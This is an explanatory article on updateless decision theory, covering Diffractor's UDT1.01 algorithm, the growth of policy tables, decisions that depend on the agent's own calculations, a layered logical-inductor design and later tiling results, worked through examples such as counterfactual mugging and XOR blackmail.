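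Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces the framework and applies it to repeated versions of several problems, including counterfactual mugging and Newcomb's problem. The result that connects success in the framework to success in the original problem depends on a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, a mispredicted agent must have some chance of reaching the situation in which it would prove the prediction wrong. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition because the coin can land either way, but transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor does not. If such a predictor somehow wrongly expected the agent to take both boxes, it would leave box B empty, and the agent would never face the full box.

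### Tracking only expected utility

Kosoy's agent needs its policy for the histories that didn't happen, but only to calculate λ and β. Diffractor proposes estimating quantities like these without working out every detail they depend on.

For example, someone might believe that they are generally better off being a person who keeps secrets, even when revealing one looks like a good idea. They may have learned this from experience without knowing who trusted them because of it, or what those people did as a result. They need only a rough estimate of how much the habit helps overall.

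In the same way, an agent could store one number for each action at each future history, giving the action's effect on its current expected utility. It would no longer record which other histories the action affects. This reduces the description to about |A| · |O|ⁿ numbers. Diffractor says a constant factor may be missing but is confident that the exponent is close to n rather than 2n.

| Steps | General environment | Locally affine | Effects on current expected utility only |
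| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4,096 | 256 | 16 |
| 10 | about 4 × 10³¹¹ | about 4.2 million | 2,048 |
| 20 | about 10³¹⁵⁶⁵⁹ | about 4.4 trillion | about 2.1 million |

These figures are for two actions and two observations. If an agent made a new table at each of the ten steps, covering only the histories it could still reach, it would store 4,072 numbers in total.

Since expected utility is usually not affine, the stored numbers are again slopes at a baseline policy, and they become outdated when the policy changes. In the coin game, an agent that asks for $10 on both sides would record that switching to $20 on heads costs it $10 whenever the coin lands heads, which is true only as long as it asks for $10 on tails. The smaller table reduces the computation but doesn't help the agent find the better policy.

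### Grouping similar situations

Even the shortest of these descriptions doubles in length with every step, and at forty steps it would contain about 2.2 trillion numbers. Diffractor suggests that an agent could treat similar histories as one situation and store a single set of estimates for each group. If the number of groups grew only polynomially with the number of steps, so would the length of the description. Diffractor admits to having no principled way to choose the groups, and so keeps the exponential version.

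One simple scheme would ignore the order of the observations and track only the step number and how many 1s the agent has seen. A ten-step problem would then have 55 groups instead of 1,023 histories, and a forty-step problem would have 820 instead of about a trillion. This would work well for an agent estimating the bias of a coin, since the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias, but badly if "0, then 1" and "1, then 0" called for different responses.

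A bad grouping can keep an agent from reliably winning even an easy coordination game. If the agent groups the inputs 1 and 2 in Dai's problem, both copies use the same estimates, and the best they can do is flip independent coins for an expected $5 each. In Slepnev's second button game, grouping the two instructions while still describing the actions as "press 1" and "press 2" would prevent the agent from obeying both. With the actions described as "obey" and "disobey", the agent could group the instructions without losing anything, because the best response to each is to obey. The agent therefore needs to know which differences between situations matter before it can safely ignore the others, and finding that out may require some of the search that the grouping was meant to avoid.

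## Observations that come from the agent's own thinking

Gradient ascent, like a search over complete maps, requires numbers for how each action would change the agent's prospects. A real agent has to calculate these numbers and may not finish until long after its first decision. The result of a calculation can change what the agent does, just as seeing a full box can. But the policies that updateless decision theory compares assign responses only to what the agent observes in its environment.

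Diffractor counts any data that can affect the agent's actions as an observation. An observation is plannable if the agent can decide beforehand how to respond to it, and unplanned if it can't or didn't. The histories in Diffractor's model are plannable. Unplanned observations include the agent's estimate of how much an action would help, its guess about its own policy, and its forecast of what it will see next.

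The agent can't avoid the problem by putting everything into its prior. A short program can define a prior whose consequences take years to work out, and an agent that works them out is again reacting to the results of long computations.

An agent can still have beliefs about such results before it knows them. One way to form them is with a logical inductor, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as a market in mathematical sentences. Each day it gives every sentence a price, which serves as the sentence's probability, while a slow process keeps proving new theorems. By definition, no trader running in polynomial time can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount. An agent could run a logical inductor for a while, read off the prices it needs and then fix its policy. It could then plan its responses to what it later saw in the environment, but not to the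 prices it had already read.

Others had run into this difficulty earlier. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists "no updatelessness for computations" as one of the two obstacles. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a proposal based on a related method. The proposal failed because the method handles uncertainty about which theory is true, but not uncertainty about what a computation will return.

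### Adding the results to the table

Suppose an agent sees one of two signals and then chooses between two actions. A map assigns an action to each signal, so there are four possible maps. To choose among them, the agent estimates how much one of the actions would help, and the estimate is either +0.03 or −0.02. If the agent wants to plan for the estimate too, each map must assign an action to every combination of signal and estimate. There are four combinations, and so 16 maps.

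Choosing among the 16 maps requires more information. For example, the agent needs to know how its action when the estimate is +0.03 affects expected utility when the estimate is −0.02. This takes another calculation, and the agent has no plan for the result. It can add that result to the table, but choosing among the new maps then takes a further calculation, and the agent has no plan for that result either.

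| Rounds of results added | Entries | Maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 256 |
| 3 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

These figures assume that each round produces only one new result, with two possible values. In the ten-step problem with two observations, adding one such result before each action would raise the number of table entries from 1,023 to 699,050. No matter how many rounds the agent adds, it still has to choose a map, and choosing well requires results that aren't in the table.

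Some calculations fit into an advance plan. A commenter on Abram Demski's *In defense of open-minded UDT* (2024) gave the example of two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, where a long computation would reveal which is which. The agent can plan to run the computation and then open the envelope with the $100. If there is no time for that, opening one at random would lose $4,950 on average, so the agent plans to open neither. It can make this plan because it already knows what each result would mean. Planning is harder when the agent has yet to discover how a result bears on its choice.

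### The value of deciding late

Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B, and two states of the world are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Best action in each state | 10 | 6 | 8 |

If the agent has to settle on one action now, it takes A and expects 6. If it can wait until it knows the state, it expects 8. Waiting can't lower this figure, because the best action in each state is at least as good there as whichever action the agent would have fixed in advance. Writing f(x, a) for the utility of action a in state x,

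E[max_a f(x, a)] ≥ max_a E[f(x, a)].

An agent that chooses its map in advance can do as well as one that waits, since "A in state 1, B in state 2" is also worth 8. This holds only if the table has an entry for each state, the agent knows the utilities when it chooses the map, and its choice does not affect the probabilities of the states.

If it does affect them, early commitment can be better. Suppose a predictor makes state 1 90% likely if the agent would choose A in state 2, and 10% likely otherwise. An agent that waits and then picks the better action will choose B in state 2, so it expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. An agent that commits to A in both states expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2.

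Waiting can also be worse if the agent's later thinking is unreliable. In the original example, suppose the agent works out the state by a calculation that is wrong with probability e, and trusts the result completely. It gets 8 on average when the calculation is right and 3 when it is wrong, so its expected payoff is 8 − 5e. If e is above 0.4, it would do better to settle on A at the start.

Diffractor argues that a logical inductor will eventually favour thinking longer before acting, for the reason the inequality gives. The argument also assumes that, for each action, the expected utility of committing to it now is no higher than the estimate the agent expects its later self to give that action. Diffractor calls this assumption dubious. It can fail if the agent expects its later estimates to be poor, or if an opponent sees commitments made now but isn't clever enough to predict what the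 agent would decide later.

An updateless agent can treat these cases differently. Martín Soto points out in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that the agent may let a later action depend on later information if its prior favours doing so, and may refuse if it expects other agents to exploit that dependence.

However, the prior may favour ignoring evidence that the agent ought to use. In Demski's example, an AI gives even odds to two hypotheses about what is valuable, rainbows or puppies, and will later see evidence that settles the question. Making as many rainbows as possible is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable. Making as many puppies as possible is worth 90 if puppies are valuable, because puppies are harder to make. The following table gives the prior expected utility of each policy in two cases. In the first, what the AI makes has value under a hypothesis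 only if it is made in the world where that hypothesis is true. In the second, it has the same value whichever world it is made in.

| Policy | Own world only | Both worlds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the evidence | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Do the opposite of what the evidence suggests | 0 | 95 |

Demski calls hypotheses of the second sort "nosy neighbors". They lead the AI to make rainbows even after it has learned that puppies are what matters. The evidence is plannable and the AI could use it, but its prior favors making rainbows anyway. Demski thinks a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense of this kind, which is hard to rule out without learning.

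Diffractor sets a modest standard for an agent that can't plan everything. The agent's way of responding to its calculations needn't be the best one, but the agent should never do worse than if it had committed to a plan based only on plannable observations. Otherwise, it would have reason to wish that it couldn't think.

### The UDT1.01 algorithm

Diffractor tried to meet this standard with the UDT1.01 algorithm. It was due to appear in the eighth of ten posts, but the index of *UDT1.01* lists only five, and in November 2026 the sequence's page still listed the eighth as forthcoming. In the opening post, Diffractor admitted to not quite having formalised updateless decision theory, but could see the outlines of an algorithm. The third and fourth posts describe those outlines without giving the full equations.

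In the simpler model, all the agent's possible selves agree about how its actions affect what it observes. An agent that must calculate those effects will have different estimates at different histories, so its selves may work against each other. UDT1.01 therefore needs a rule for choosing whose estimates to use. It picks actions the way the crude version of gradient ascent does, but its estimate of each action's effect has four parts.

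| Part | What it measures | Whose beliefs it uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Effects on the agent's future | The present self's |
| Retrocausal | Effects on the agent's past, through predictions of what it would do | Those of the past self that expects the choice to affect it |
| Acausal | Effects on branches the agent is not in | Those of the latest past self that didn't know which branch it would be in |
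| Correction | Mistakes the past self expected later, because the later self would overlook the special power of early commitments | The past self's |

In counterfactual mugging, for example, the money the agent hands over is a causal cost, and the prize it would have received if the coin had landed the other way is an acausal benefit. The agent judges that benefit by the beliefs it held just before it learned how the coin had landed.

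XOR blackmail, another problem Diffractor discusses, involves a retrocausal effect. Your house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost you $10,000. Omega sends you a letter if either you have termites or you would send $100 in response, but not both. If you would pay, you get the letter whenever you don't have termites, and your expected loss is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = $199. If you would refuse, you get it only when you do have termites, and your expected loss is $100. A policy of paying makes the letter more likely without making termites less likely, so you should refuse.

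The rule behind the table is to use the most recent self that could still have committed to the action and had not yet seen the action's effects. A later self would already know what had happened and wouldn't care about changing its probability, while an earlier self would prefer to leave the commitment to a better-informed successor. The agent doesn't have its future beliefs yet, and its selves in other branches can't bind it. There may not even be a fact about what those other selves believe. For instance, nothing determines what the agent would think if the digits of pi were different.

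The agent adds the four parts together, so new information can outweigh an old commitment. Suppose an earlier self thought keeping secrets was worth 5 to it and expected to gain only 1 by revealing this one. If the agent now finds that revealing the secret would gain 8, it reveals it. In Diffractor's example, a promise suited to situations where one life is at stake need not hold when the whole world is at stake. The agent weights every part except the causal one by influence measures, so if the totals of those measures are limited, causal effects should decide most of its choices.

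Diffractor claims an optimality result for this algorithm. Imagine an agent that chooses a procedure at random at each history and runs it on whatever estimates it has. Let π(h) be the mixture of procedures it uses at history h. Then for any mixture, any history and any rival procedure A, if ε is small enough,

EU[(1 − ε) · π(h) + ε · UDT1.01] ≥ EU[(1 − ε) · π(h) + ε · A].

Mixing in a little UDT1.01 does at least as well as mixing in the same amount of anything else. Diffractor concludes that the agent should use UDT1.01 for everything, just as the ideal meal would be all salt if replacing a little of any meal with salt were always the best way to improve it.

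But the result covers only small changes, and UDT1.01 recommends different actions to agents with different beliefs. In the coin game, if an agent knows it asks for $10 on both sides, UDT1.01 recommends that it keep doing so, and does better in the comparison than a procedure that always asks for $20. If an agent asks for $20 on both sides, UDT1.01 recommends $20 and again does better in the comparison. So the inequality can hold for both agents even though one keeps earning half as much as the other.

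Diffractor called the assumptions behind the result "concerningly strong" and promised to discuss them in a later post. The five published posts don't include the proof or a full list of the assumptions, so readers can't check the result. The algorithm also needs a source of beliefs, and Diffractor could not get it to work with a logical inductor as that source.

### Asking an earlier self

An agent using UDT1.01 often consults an earlier self about a situation that self never considered. The earlier self can't have answered every question of the form "how would this action at that history affect my expected utility now?", because there are exponentially many of them. Diffractor proposes storing the earlier self's beliefs as an algorithm that takes a question from a later self and computes what the earlier self would have thought.

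If the algorithm works on a question for too long, it gives the earlier self knowledge that self never had. This causes a problem in counterlogical mugging, which replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega settled the terms before it knew whether the trillionth digit was odd or even. The digit is even, so Omega asks you for $10. If it had been odd, you could have won $100. Paying could only have earned you money in a logically impossible world, but if you had heard about the deal without knowing the digit, you would have valued it at $45. An agent that works out the digit before judging the deal will refuse, so it will do worse at such deals as it gets better at mathematics.

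Diffractor suggests letting the agent's thinking time grow in proportion to the length of the question. The position of the trillionth digit takes about a dozen symbols to write down, and a dozen steps are far too few to find the digit, so the agent pays. If the deal depends on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can tell almost at once and refuses to pay. It also refuses if Omega spends months spelling out the digit's position as "1 + 1 + 1 …", since that leaves plenty of time to calculate the digit. One commenter thought the difficulty of the calculation was irrelevant. He cared about whether you trust Omega not to have done the calculation before making the offer, and to have been willing to pay.

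An ordinary logical inductor can't answer such questions separately. Its traders can look at the price of any sentence before betting on any other, so it has to work out all its prices together. It also has to check that no trader overspends, which would be impossible with infinitely many sentences to bet on.

To get around both problems, Diffractor imagines a hotel with infinitely many floors, where every sentence of length n has a room on floor n.

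1. Each day, a trader takes some money from a bank on the ground floor and starts climbing.
2. On floor n, it bets on the sentences there. It may look only at prices for sentences of length n or less, from that day or earlier.
3. It leaves some money on the floor for its next visit and carries the rest up.
4. When a proof of a sentence arrives, the bank works out which traders had bought shares in it and pays them on the ground floor the next day.

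The price of a sentence never depends on longer sentences or later days. To find what the inductor would have thought on day 3 about a sentence of length 40, a later self needs to consider at most 3 × 40 = 120 combinations of day and length, each with finitely many sentences. A trader's bets on sentences of a given length can't exceed the money it brought from shorter lengths plus the money it already had at that length, so its bets on longer sentences don't need to be checked. The calculation is finite but may be slow, since even a two-symbol alphabet could allow about a trillion sentences of length 40.

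The ban on looking at higher floors has a serious drawback. An agent's expected utility today should equal the average estimate it expects to have later. In an ordinary logical inductor, traders can profit from any gap between the two, which helps to close it. In the hotel, a trader may be able to notice the gap only by looking at a longer sentence, which the rules forbid. Diffractor's argument that an agent would want to rewrite itself to use UDT1.01 relies on such a trade. The hotel therefore provides beliefs that the algorithm can query, but removes part of the argument for using it. Merging the lower floors would allow some of these trades, but only for sentences up to a fixed length.

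Another problem is that traders can push prices to extremes with very small bets. The market could then give many situations a large influence on the agent's early prospects, locking in bad decisions, without any trader risking much money. Diffractor suggested auctions in which a trader would have to put down a substantial sum for each claim of such influence and wait a day for a refund, but had not worked out how to implement them.

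Prices also become unreliable far up the hotel. A trader that carries money to very distant floors waits a long time to get it back, so it can't correct those prices on most days. Diffractor is nearly certain that for any constant c, sentences of length up to c · n will eventually have sensible prices on day n. An early self's beliefs about much longer sentences may be worthless, so the agent should consult a later self about them.

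### Later work

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a later approach to the underlying problem, in which an agent compares whole policies afresh at every step. The agent scores each policy by its worst-case expected reward, samples an action from the best one, and updates when it sees the result. To make this possible, it considers only a finite set of candidate policies.

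Demski and colleagues argue that nobody could build a powerful agent by having it choose every response in one computation, because an agent needs to do new thinking when a situation arises. They cite Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's principle that an agent should be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do. They find UDT1.0 more promising than UDT1.1 in this respect, because UDT1.0 considers each response while still uncertain about the others.

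Demski and colleagues also study when an agent would want to modify itself. A UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if a policy's utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For UDT1.0, their simplest proof needs a further assumption: if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. This assumption fails in the coin game when the agent expects its other self to ask for $10. They call the assumption unjustifiable and replace it with more detailed ones.

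Their proofs don't cover an agent that is still working out the consequences of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which had appeared by June 2026, extends the UDT1.0 result to an agent that learns with a logical inductor. Under its conditions, any advantage the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over time. In one version, the agent's response to one observation must give no evidence about its response to another, and some response must be best whatever its other responses are. Slepnev's second button game can meet the latter condition, because obeying is always better, but the coin game can't. Another version replaces both conditions with a requirement that the agent keep exploring.
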